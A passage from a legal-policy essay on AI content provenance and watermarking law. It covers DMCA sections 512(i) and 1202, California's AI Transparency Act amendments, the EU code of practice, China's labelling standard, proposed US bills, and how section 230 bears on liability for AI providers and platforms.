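A third kind of dispute concerns tools that users can use to remove a mark. In *Wolk v. Kodak Imaging Network* (2012), some users of a photo-sharing site removed watermarks with the site's editing tools. A New York court held that providing the tools was not interference. Drawing on that case, the Southern District of California suggested in *Gardner* that a provider might interfere if it "advises or encourages" users to conceal that a work is under copyright. This is close to a test of purpose. A social network with an ordinary cropping tool would pass it, but one that advertised a button for removing AI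 watermarks probably would not.

Other remarks by judges suggest a wider duty. Walker quoted the Second Circuit's earlier warning, in Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, that a provider takes a legal risk if it refuses to "accommodate or implement" an STM. The word "implement" is not in the statute's STM condition. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit imagined a digital version of the © symbol that would make a site's software reject marked uploads automatically. Neither court was interpreting the duty for an actual standard, so these remarks only weakly support the view that platforms must deploy STMs.

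### The Shutterstock ruling of 2026

The metadata argument arose again in the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026). Shutterstock sells licences for stock pictures and adds about 200,000 images a day. Its software removes all metadata from each upload before a reviewer sees it, and the uploader can then supply a new title, description and keywords. Three contributors uploaded 337 photographs by Elliot McGucken without his consent. Shutterstock licensed 165 of them for a total of $2,131.60.

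McGucken argued that removing the metadata interfered with an STM. Goldman's *Photo Licensing Service Qualifies for DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor*, written when McGucken lost in the lower court, notes that similar arguments had failed in another photographer's earlier case against Shutterstock. The appeals court agreed with the lower court on this point. McGucken's only evidence was an expert's statement that photographers rely on metadata to organise, sort and track their work. This showed that one side found metadata useful, but did not identify a consensus or a standards process. McGucken also cited several articles on appeal, but the judges refused to consider them because the lower court had never seen them.

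This time the Second Circuit gave its own reasoning, and it adopted Walker's view that the copyright owner must prove that an STM exists. It did not decide whether better evidence could show that a metadata format is an STM, or whether automatic deletion would then count as interference. Shutterstock did not secure its safe harbor either. The court sent the case back partly to find out whether Shutterstock's reviewers choose pictures by their own taste, in which case the company is no longer simply storing them at users' direction.

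### Section 1202, a ban that needs no standard

McGucken also sued under section 1202 of the DMCA, which protects "copyright management information" (CMI). CMI includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and the terms for using it. Crusey's *Section 1202(b) and AI* explains that nobody may intentionally remove or alter CMI "without the authority of the copyright owner or the law". It is also unlawful to distribute works knowing that someone has removed their CMI in this way. Both bans apply only if the person also knows, or in a civil case has reason to know, that the act will help or hide an infringement.

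Unlike ignoring an STM, breaking the ban is unlawful in itself. A successful plaintiff can choose damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proving a loss of that size.

Section 1202 needs no standards process because Congress defined CMI by the information it conveys. A photographer's name can qualify whether it is in a metadata field or printed under the picture. To get around the consensus requirement for STMs, BWP Media argued that metadata must be an STM because courts had treated it as CMI. Walker disagreed because the definition of an STM does not mention CMI.

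The limit on section 1202 lies in what the defendant knew. Lawyers call it "double scienter", because a plaintiff has to prove two states of mind. For a platform that distributes stripped pictures, they are:

1. The platform knew that someone had removed the CMI without permission from the copyright owner or the law.
2. It knew, or had reason to know, that distributing the picture would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

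McGucken could prove neither. Shutterstock admitted that it strips CMI from every image, but said it does so mainly to keep out computer viruses and avoid spreading personal information. The record contained no evidence that Shutterstock knew McGucken had not agreed to the removal, or that it had reason to expect the removal to help infringers. The Second Circuit contrasted this with an earlier case in which BuzzFeed had removed or altered the CMI of a particular photograph, knowing that this would conceal its lack of permission to use it.

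Section 1202 is thus weakest against bulk stripping, a common way that manifests are lost. A platform that treats all files alike rarely knows anything about a particular file. In *Beyond Infringement*, a note about lawsuits over AI training, Bersh (2026) argues that courts have applied the knowledge requirement so lightly that it barely limits liability. *McGucken* suggests otherwise, at least for platforms with an innocent reason for stripping metadata from every file.

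Courts also disagree about how closely the stripped copy must match the original. Some require it to be identical, and one in California rejected a claim over artworks that differed only in opacity and position. Others accept a similar copy. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on the question in February 2026, in a case about GitHub's AI coding tool. If the stricter view prevails, platforms might argue that a recompressed picture is no longer the same work.

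### When nobody owns the copyright

A more basic problem is that fully AI-generated content may have no copyright owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work needs a human author to have copyright. The Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt alone does not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. If the user made the flooded street picture with only a prompt, no one owns the copyright in it.

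Section 1202 is a poor fit for such a picture because the Second Circuit requires a plaintiff to show CMI connected with "a copyrighted work", and the picture is not copyrighted. Other courts might be less strict because, as Bersh observes, section 1202 does not expressly require that the work qualify for copyright, and a plaintiff does not have to register the work before suing.

The second state of mind is a bigger obstacle. Removing a mark must help or hide the infringement of a right under copyright law, and nobody can infringe copyright in an uncopyrighted picture. If someone strips the manifest to pass the flooded street off as a news photograph, the purpose is to deceive viewers about the flood, and section 1202 does not cover that kind of deception. The mark also may not be CMI, since a record that a model generated the picture names neither an author nor a copyright owner.

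A photographer who takes a picture of a real flood and uses an AI tool to erase a parked car still owns the copyright in the photograph, because it contains enough human work. A manifest with the photographer's name would contain CMI, and anyone who removed that information to hide an infringement could be liable. Section 1202 therefore protects the marks on a retouched photograph more than those on a wholly invented scene, although viewers need a warning more for the invented scene. California's ban on stripping provenance data avoids this problem because it does not depend on copyright.

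## How do current laws on marking AI content choose their standards?

Section 512(i) left the choice of standard to copyright owners and online services, who have never chosen one. Lawmakers who want AI-generated content marked have turned to other methods. California relies on specifications from established standards bodies. The European Commission published a code of practice drafted by independent experts, and China's government issued a mandatory standard.

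### The wider pattern

AI providers have little commercial reason to mark their output. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) expect that, without outside pressure, providers may put other financial priorities ahead of marking. They cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

One review covered 43 bills and laws from January 2022 to early January 2025. Thirty-two came from 18 US states, ten came from Congress, and one was the EU's AI Act. Only seven had become law, and most of the rest died when a legislative session ended.

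These documents have little in common. Some deal with election advertising, some would require watermarks on everything an AI system produces, and some would make it a crime to remove a disclosure. Even "watermarking" means an invisible pattern in some documents but also covers metadata in others, so a company required to "watermark" its pictures could have different obligations in different states. By contrast, Fábrega and colleagues found that lawmakers used "content provenance" very consistently to mean information, in a file or its metadata, about the file's authenticity, origin and changes.

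The study compares the documents by six features: the content covered, the uses of it, the duties, the mechanisms that satisfy those duties, the properties the mechanisms must have, and the penalties. It does not list the choice of technical standard separately, although that choice largely determines what a duty to mark means in practice. Laws passed since the study's cutoff address the choice more directly.

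### California's duties

California's AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 in 2024. It requires AI providers to put a "latent disclosure", a mark that people do not notice, in the images, video and audio their systems create. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking whether content came from its system. The act does not require marks on text.

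AB 853, enacted in October 2025, postponed the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also extended the act to companies that handle content or models at other stages:

- From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it. These are social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users.
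- From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required marks.
- From January 1, 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must have new devices mark what they record by default.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made platforms label any machine-readable provenance data they detected. Several industry associations opposed it. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), covers only data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", so platforms do not have to read every private format that an AI company invents.

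This limit left a gap, because SB 942 had not required AI providers to use a common standard. A provider could obey the law by marking its pictures in a format that no platform had to read. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, pointed this out in a statement printed in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his amending bill, SB 1000.

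Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a provider's mark must now be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers have a better case for compliance if they use both a C2PA manifest and a private watermark. The permanence requirement would be hard to meet with a manifest alone, since ordinary file conversion can destroy it, and the industry-standards requirement would be hard to meet with only a private watermark.

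SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers small AI providers. It dropped SB 942's requirement to offer users a visible label. If a provider knows that a licensee has altered the provider's system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers do not have to look for such changes, which limits the rule's effect on models that anyone can download and edit.

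### The flooded street on a platform in 2027

On the day he signed SB 1000, Newsom also signed AB 2713 (text in CalMatters, 2026), which rewrites the platform duties before they take effect. Suppose the AI-generated picture of a flooded street reaches a large social network in January 2027 with its C2PA manifest attached, and that C2PA's specification qualifies under the act. The network must detect the manifest, tell viewers clearly that the manifest identifies the picture as AI-generated, and name the system that made the picture.

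The network must also let viewers inspect the data about the system by displaying it, linking to a website that does, or letting viewers download it. In AB 853, the download option was for the picture with its data attached. In an April analysis of AB 2713, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that copyright owners had privately raised concerns about piracy.

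AB 2713 bars large platforms, to the extent technically feasible, from knowingly stripping provenance data or its digital signature from content that people upload, view or download. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which is broader than the platform rule. Because that rule binds only large platforms, it does not stop users from removing the data before they post the content.

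The word "knowingly" could have excused platforms that strip provenance data from every file, as the similar requirement in section 1202 often does. The duty to detect makes this excuse harder to use, because a platform's software has to look for provenance data in the content the platform distributes. A court might still have to decide whether a company knows about a manifest when its software detects it.

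AB 2713 also extends the duties beyond data "embedded into or attached to" content to data "otherwise associated with" it. This may cover a manifest that someone stripped before the upload but that can still be found through a watermark. If so, the network might also need to read the watermark, and it is unclear how far it would have to search.

A platform that complies avoids a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation but gains no special protection. The state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek the penalty in court. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a failure to comply that lasts a year would cost about $1.8 million. That is a small sum for the largest social networks, though a court might count many violations at once.

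### California's wording against section 512(i)

California's law and section 512(i) both refer to a standard without naming one, but they describe it differently. The table compares section 512(i) with California's platform duties, as amended.

| Point | Section 512(i) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "identify or protect copyrighted works" | Record the origin and modification history of content |
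| Support needed | "a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers" | "widely adopted" |
| Source of the standard | "developed" in an "open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry standards process" | "issued by an established standards-setting body" |
| Access | "available to any person on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms" | No condition |
| Cost | No "substantial costs" or "substantial burdens" for service providers | No cost limit on the standard, but the stripping ban applies only where technically feasible |
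| The service's duty | "accommodates and does not interfere with" | Detect, display, allow inspection and not knowingly strip |
| Result of failure | Loss of the safe harbor | Civil penalty |

The most important change from section 512(i) is that standards depend on companies using them rather than on a consensus. A platform can prevent a consensus by staying out of the talks, but it cannot easily stop AI providers, camera makers and software companies from adopting a specification. California's law also encourages adoption, because AI providers must now follow recognised industry standards and camera makers will have to comply with widely adopted specifications from 2028.

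However, the act does not specify who must have adopted the specification. A platform could argue that a format is not "widely adopted" until most platforms use it, which would bring back part of the old veto. Platforms still have a reason to argue this, because they have no duties without a qualifying specification. But the argument would be weak if most AI-generated pictures already carried the format.

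California's act also specifies the kind of body that must issue a standard, rather than the process for developing it, as section 512(i) does. DDEX, the music industry's data standards, would have a better chance of qualifying under wording like California's, which requires only an established body and wide use. But the act does not define "established" or require the body to be open or balanced. In theory, a few AI companies could form a body and issue a specification, and if it spread widely enough, platforms that had no vote on it would have to read marks that follow it.

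The lack of an access condition could also mean that a platform has to read marks under a specification it needs someone else's licence to use. SB 1000 reduces this problem by requiring AI providers to offer free verification tools, but providers may place reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse.

Since the 2026 amendments, the act has set slightly different tests for AI providers and platforms. Providers must follow "widely recognized industry standards", whereas platforms need only act on specifications from a standards body. A company's watermark might become such an industry standard without any standards body issuing it. A provider could lawfully use that watermark, but platforms would not have to read it. This is a smaller version of the gap that SB 1000 was meant to close.

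California also does not assign anyone to announce which specifications qualify. AB 853 does not mention C2PA, although the Senate committee's analysis discussed it as one of the industry's responses to the problem. As with section 512(i), a company may learn only after a lawsuit whether it guessed correctly.

Courts or Congress could also overturn California's choice. Courts have already blocked two of the state's laws on election deepfakes, one of which imposed disclosure duties on large platforms. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself override state law.

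### The EU's code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that a machine made or altered them. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that entered the market after that date. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), that year's amendments to the Act gave older systems until December 2, 2026.

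Organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, must visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve or read the marks in users' posts. A social network that stripped the manifest from the flooded street picture could therefore break California's rule without breaking Article 50.

The AI Act describes the qualities a mark should have but doesn't require a particular technology. Its recitals call for techniques that work reliably, resist tampering and are compatible with one another, as far as current technology allows. Examples include watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. This description is too general for an engineer to build a marking system from it alone, so the Commission used a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details.

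The Commission held a public consultation in 2025, and independent experts then led the working groups that drafted the Code. Three professors, Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, chaired the group on AI providers. Companies could comment on drafts, but the Code did not need any industry's approval. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on June 10, less than two months before the duties began.

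Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the final Code acknowledges a problem with any single method: none yet meets all the Act's requirements. Signatories must therefore combine at least two layers of marking where necessary. For the flooded street, Wilson Sonsini's account suggests the following:

1. The provider records in the metadata that AI generated the picture, then signs and time-stamps the record so that changes are detectable.
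2. It embeds an imperceptible watermark in the picture.
3. If it chooses, it also keeps a fingerprint of the picture or a log entry about its creation.
4. It offers a way for others to check the picture, usually free of charge.

The Code exempts free-form text from the metadata layer. The stated reason is that such text cannot carry metadata, but C2PA's specification now includes a way to hide a manifest in it. The Code also exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from watermarking.

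Because these are types of mark rather than a single format, two signatories could comply with different watermarks and be unable to read each other's. To address this, the Code sets a further deadline of February 2, 2027 for providers to choose one of several ways to make their watermark detection interoperable.

### What signing the Code earns

Signing the Code mainly makes it easier to show compliance. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the Code, will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that uses another method must show that its method is adequate. Companies that do not comply can face corrective orders and fines, which the AI Act caps for most companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

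Wilson Sonsini expect compliance with the Code to create a presumption of compliance with the Act, but Jones Day add that the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, must first find the Code adequate. That assessment was still under way when the Code came out. Jones Day's reading is safer, because a voluntary document does not normally bind regulators until they have approved it.

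In the EU, a provider that ignores the Code has to defend its own choice of technology. Under section 512(i), by contrast, the court in *McGucken v. Shutterstock* placed the burden of proof on the copyright owner.

The EU's arrangement also gives companies less reason to block a standard. In the earlier example, the video site lost nothing if no standard technical measure existed, so it had a reason to prevent one. An AI provider in the EU has to mark its output whether or not there is a code, and without one it would be less certain how to comply. A provider may still want a weaker code, but it gains little from having none. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, Article 50(7) allows it to write common rules itself, a fallback that Congress did not include in 1998.

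Formal European standards play a smaller role. Article 50(2) mentions technical standards only as something that may reflect the state of the art. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but this presumption doesn't cover the marking duty in Article 50. For marking, the Code largely serves the purpose that a formal standard might otherwise serve.

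The EU and California place similar demands on AI providers. The chairs of the Code's working group called the two sets of rules "aligned" in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). (The effective date in the statute is August 2.) A provider that combines signed metadata with a durable watermark could probably use much the same system in both places. The main difference is that only California requires platforms to keep and display the provenance data after publication.

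### China's mandatory standard

Fábrega and colleagues left China out of their study but mentioned its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, as perhaps the most notable source of rules outside the US and EU. In March 2025, that regulator and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The Measures took effect that September 1, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

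AI providers in China must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public. They must also add an "implicit label" to the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

Platforms must check the metadata of the content they distribute. What they tell viewers depends on what they find:

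- If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform states that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform states that it may be.
- If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected AI output.

In each case, the platform adds its own details to the metadata. A platform in China may therefore have to act on an unmarked picture, whereas California's platform duties apply only if qualifying provenance data is present. The Measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or from supplying tools to do so.

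The standard specifies the format in detail, including the names of the metadata fields. A national committee on cybersecurity standards drafted it, and companies could comment, but the standard did not need their agreement. Companies must follow it to operate lawfully, and doing so earns them no special protection.

China's rules took effect quickly, about a year after the government published the first drafts, and companies know which format qualifies. But the government's format differs from C2PA's, so a company that sells its AI system worldwide may have to write two sets of metadata into the same picture. If the required format proves weak, companies still have to use it until the government changes the standard.

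### Two bills in Congress

Congress has considered both a voluntary approach and one that relies more on regulators. The voluntary one is the COPIED Act, which the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee summarises in *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025). Under the act, the Commerce Department's head of standards and technology would help develop guidelines for "voluntary, consensus-based standards" on watermarks, provenance information and the detection of synthetic content.

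Under the COPIED Act, companies that develop or deploy generative AI would have two years to give users the option of attaching provenance information. Users could decline, so AI-generated images might still circulate without a mark. The bill would ban removing provenance information, except for security research. It would also require consent before anyone used copyrighted works with provenance information to train AI or generate synthetic content.

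This is the closest of the current proposals to section 512(i) because it relies on voluntary consensus, but it would have a government official bring the parties together. It would also let copyright owners sue over misuse of their marked works. But according to the committee's summary, following the voluntary standards would not give a company any legal protection, so companies would have less reason to reach a consensus than they would with a safe harbor.

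The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Brian Schatz, takes the second approach. It covers realistic images, video and audio if AI has materially changed their meaning and a reasonable person would not expect that AI was involved. The flooded street would probably qualify, while an obvious cartoon of a flood would not.

The AI provider would have to add both a visible label and a machine-readable mark identifying the system, its version, and the date and time. It would also have to ensure that users and platforms could detect the mark without undue expense. Platforms with at least ten million monthly US users, or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue, would have to identify marked content to viewers. They could not remove the mark, even when content moved to another platform.

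The machine-readable mark would have to conform to, or work with, standards specified by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and a new working group. The director of NIST would set up the group within 90 days of enactment. Its members would include AI developers, platforms, standards groups, news organisations, privacy advocates, cryptography specialists and representatives of people harmed by AI-generated content. The group would have one year to publish its standards, so they should be available about 15 months after enactment.

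The membership is broader than the two sides in section 512(i). The bill doesn't require members to reach a consensus and contains no voting rule. A few members could delay the work, but they could not use a lack of agreement to block a standard, as copyright owners accused online services of doing. Having NIST lead the work also addresses one objection to the SMART Copyright Act, that the Copyright Office had no engineers.

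The bill's main incentive is a safe harbor from its own marking requirements. The FTC could specify interoperable standards that satisfy those requirements, and any AI provider or platform that followed them would be "deemed in compliance". Platforms would have to identify marked content even if the FTC set no standards, so a standard would reduce their legal risk. Under section 512(i), a new standard instead adds a condition that a service could fail to meet. The bill's weakness is that the FTC "may" specify these standards but does not have to.

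The bill would separately prohibit adding false marks deceptively and selling tools whose main purpose is removing marks to deceive people. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, and AI providers and platforms harmed by a violation could sue. Statutory damages could reach $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or $25,000 for a violation.

The AI Labeling Act does not expressly override state law, so companies might have to meet both the FTC's standards and California's wording. One format could satisfy both if the working group chose a specification that a standards body had already issued. Both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

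### The regimes by who chooses

The table begins with the rules that leave most of the choice to industry and ends with the one that leaves least.

| Regime | Who chooses the standard | Who must act, and from when | What following it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512(i) | Copyright owners and service providers, by broad consensus | Service providers, since 1998, if a standard exists | Keeps the copyright safe harbor available |
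| COPIED Act (bill) | Voluntary consensus, with help from the Commerce Department | AI developers and deployers, within two years | No special protection in the committee's summary |
| California | Standards bodies issue specifications and wide adoption makes them count | AI providers since August 2, 2026; platforms from January 1, 2027; device makers from January 1, 2028 | Avoids civil penalties |
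| European Union | Independent experts drafted the Code and the Commission published it | AI providers since August 2, 2026, or December 2 for older systems | Easier proof of compliance, if regulators find the Code adequate |
| AI Labeling Act (bill) | The FTC and a working group set up by NIST | AI providers and large platforms, after enactment | Deemed compliance, if the FTC specifies qualifying standards |
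| China | The government | AI providers and platforms, since September 1, 2025 | Lawful operation, with no extra protection |

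## How would the 512(i) rule be rewritten for AI-generated content?

Section 512(i) depends on copyright owners who want to mark their works and on online services that fear copyright damages. AI-generated content has no close equivalent of either. A version for AI would need to require AI providers to add marks and give companies an incentive other than a copyright safe harbor to follow the standard.

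### The rule, part by part

Under section 512(i), copyright owners help choose the measure, apply it to their works, and sue services that ignore it. No single group could do all of this for AI marks. The AI provider can add the mark, but it has little reason to sue a platform for removing it. Viewers have the most to gain from marks, but they cannot add them, and a viewer who believes a false picture rarely loses enough money to justify a lawsuit. A public agency would probably have to enforce the rule.

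The rule would apply to platforms instead of service providers, because platforms receive marked files from users and pass them on. It would cover technical measures that identify content as AI-generated, rather than measures that identify or protect copyrighted works. It would omit "protect" because AI marks are not meant to prevent copying.

| Part of the rule | Section 512(i) | Version for AI-generated content |
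|---|---|---|
| Who applies the measure | Copyright owners, if they choose | AI providers, as a duty |
| Who must respect it | Service providers | Platforms |
| What it identifies | A copyrighted work | Content that an AI system generated |
| Who must agree on it | Copyright owners and service providers | AI providers, platforms and organisations that rely on marks |
| Whose costs count | Service providers' | AI providers' and platforms' |
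| What a company loses by ignoring it | The copyright safe harbor | A presumption that it met a separate marking duty |
| Who enforces it | Copyright owners, in infringement suits | A public agency |

The duty in the first row is the largest addition. Section 512(i) places duties only on the services that receive marked files, because copyright owners already have a financial reason to protect their works. If an AI provider leaves its picture of a flooded street unmarked, the harm falls on people who think the flood is real.

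The consensus requirement also works differently with these parties. In 1998 one side wanted strong measures and the other would have to accommodate them, so a measure that both accepted was likely to be useful and affordable. AI providers and platforms would both pay for marking and neither gains much from it, so on their own they might agree on a cheap, weak measure. The table therefore adds organisations that rely on marks, such as newsrooms that check pictures before publishing them.

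Some companies would also be on both sides. Google, for example, makes AI images and runs YouTube. That could make agreement easier, since such a company can test a mark from creation to display. But it could leave smaller platforms with a standard designed around a larger company's products.

### Why section 512's own protection does not fit

The simplest rewrite would keep the safe harbor of section 512 and add marking as a condition, though the safe harbor barely covers generated output. The definition of "service provider" in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* is broad enough to include most companies that offer an online service, so ChatGPT's owner probably qualifies. But each safe harbor covers something a company does with other people's material, such as storing it "at the direction of a user", and none covers making a new picture. An AI company that runs a public gallery of users' images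 might be protected for storing them, but not for generating them.

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, describe three ways in which generative AI upsets the assumptions behind section 512:

- Several companies may share responsibility for one output, including those that supplied the training data, developed the model and offered it to the public.
- The AI provider takes an active part in producing the output, whereas section 512 was written for companies that store or carry what users post.
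- Notice and takedown assumes a fixed file in a known place, but an AI system produces its output on demand and delivers it straight to one user.

The last problem is that the statute requires a takedown notice to give enough information for the service to locate the material. A photographer who finds a copy of a picture on a social network can send its web address. But if a chatbot produces a near-copy in a private conversation, the photographer will probably never learn of it, and removing that copy would not stop the system from making another.

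Even if the 512(i) rule fit AI-generated content perfectly, it would not help much with deceptive content. The AI-generated image of a flooded street does not copy anyone's photograph, so its maker faces no copyright claim and would not benefit from a copyright safe harbor.

### What AI providers can be sued for

A safe harbor is valuable only to the extent that it removes liability a company would otherwise face. Outside copyright, that depends mainly on whether section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 already protects the company. Under section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so Congress had to make a separate bargain over copyright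 in 1998.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is information provided by "another". The user supplies the prompt, but the company's system writes the words or draws the picture. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230, thinks it does not protect the company in this case, according to Reason. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), a round-up of scholarship in The Regulatory Review, reports that the lawyer Graham Ryan expects courts to refuse protection where an AI system materially contributes to the content.

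Courts have not settled whether a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) surveys the cases up to August 2026. A federal court in California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, judges of the same court treated AI tools that improve or rewrite advertisements as possibly unprotected, and deferred deciding how much Meta had contributed.

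AI companies have sometimes avoided the question of whether section 230 applies to them. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who pointed out that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not relied on section 230 in a lawsuit against it. OpenAI didn't rely on it either when a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law by arguing that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact. This avoided the risk of a ruling that section 230 did not apply.

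Google has been less successful so far. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation suit over Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge acknowledged that the case raised new issues but relied on ordinary defamation law. The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

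Other plaintiffs rely on different kinds of law. The family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot argued that the chatbot was a defective product. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Their case could test the boundaries of section 230, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

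AI providers therefore face liability for the content itself, not for failing to mark it. A watermark would do little for the teenagers, who are harmed even if everyone knows that the pictures are fake. It would also do little for Starbuck unless readers saw a warning and disbelieved the accusation. Immunity for marked content would take away these people's claims in exchange for a watermark that hardly helps them.

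An AI-generated picture of a flooded street may frighten a whole town, but it names nobody and copies nothing, so quite possibly nobody could sue over it. Marks would be most useful against this kind of general deception, but this is also where a promise of immunity offers the AI provider least, because it may face no lawsuits.

Marking can increase a provider's legal risk, because a signed record that its system made a picture is good evidence for anyone suing over that picture. A provider that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to leave its output unmarked. Federal law imposes no general duty to mark AI-generated content, and the clearest US penalty for leaving it unmarked currently comes from California's AI Transparency Act.

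### Why platforms have even less to escape

If a user posts the picture of the flooded street on a social network, section 230 generally protects the network from claims over the post and may also protect its decision to recommend the picture. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that section 230 covered Facebook's algorithms even though they had suggested terrorist content to users. A new immunity for platforms that preserve marks would mostly duplicate protection they already have.

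The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty applies whether or not an image carries a machine-readable mark, so preserving marks would not reduce a platform's liability under the Act.

Courts have also begun to narrow section 230. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that it did not protect TikTok for recommending a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child. A New York appeals court disagreed in 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court warned that a platform would face effectively unlimited liability for other people's content if it lost protection for using algorithms to select posts.

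In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *Section 230*, call this a major loss for online services, because section 230 was valuable mainly for ending weak cases early. If courts continue in this direction, platforms will face more legal risk from users' posts, which would make a new immunity more attractive to them.

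Congress could instead make section 230 immunity depend on preserving marks. This would be the closest equivalent of section 512(i) for platforms, since it would put a valuable protection at risk. But the penalty would be far out of proportion, because a platform that mishandled the manifest on one picture might become liable for defamation in millions of unrelated posts. Platforms would also have the same reason to block a marking standard as online services have to block an STM.

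Section 230 also matters if states write the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a federal judge struck down AB 2655, a California law on election deepfakes, after challengers argued that it treated platforms as publishers of their users' content. A platform might make the same argument against a state duty to display marks, but the argument seems weaker there because the platform would be passing on information about a picture's origin and would not have to judge or remove the post. A federal marking law could avoid the dispute by stating how it relates to section 230.

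### Immunity, presumption or fine

A marking rule could give companies immunity from other claims if they follow the standard. It could instead require marks regardless of any standard and presume that companies following one have complied. Or it could fine companies that ignore a standard, in which case they would have no duty until one exists.

In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI provider would spend $200,000 a year to mark its output under a common standard.

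- **Immunity.** The provider expects to pay $50,000 a year in damages over its output. Following the standard would remove that liability.
- **Presumption.** The provider must mark its output whether or not there is a standard, and expects $1 million a year in penalties if it doesn't. Its own marking method would also cost $200,000, plus $100,000 for lawyers and experts to show that the method is adequate. With a standard, that extra cost falls to $10,000.
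- **Fine.** The provider expects $1 million a year in fines if it ignores a standard.

| Incentive | No standard exists | The provider follows the standard | The provider does not mark its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $50,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Presumption | $300,000 | $210,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fine | $0 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The table leaves the $50,000 in damages out of the last two rows, where it would be the same in every column. The first column of the presumption row assumes that the provider uses its own method.

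On these figures, immunity would not persuade the provider to mark its output, because marking costs more than the damages it expects to pay. If it expected to pay $2 million in damages, it would mark its output to get the immunity. It would also want a standard to exist, since it could not get the immunity without one. A new immunity would work better in this respect than section 512(i), which protects services before any standard exists. But injured people would lose the $2 million in compensation that the provider saves.

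A fine makes the provider follow a standard once one exists. But the provider saves $200,000 a year if no standard appears, so it has a reason to prevent one.

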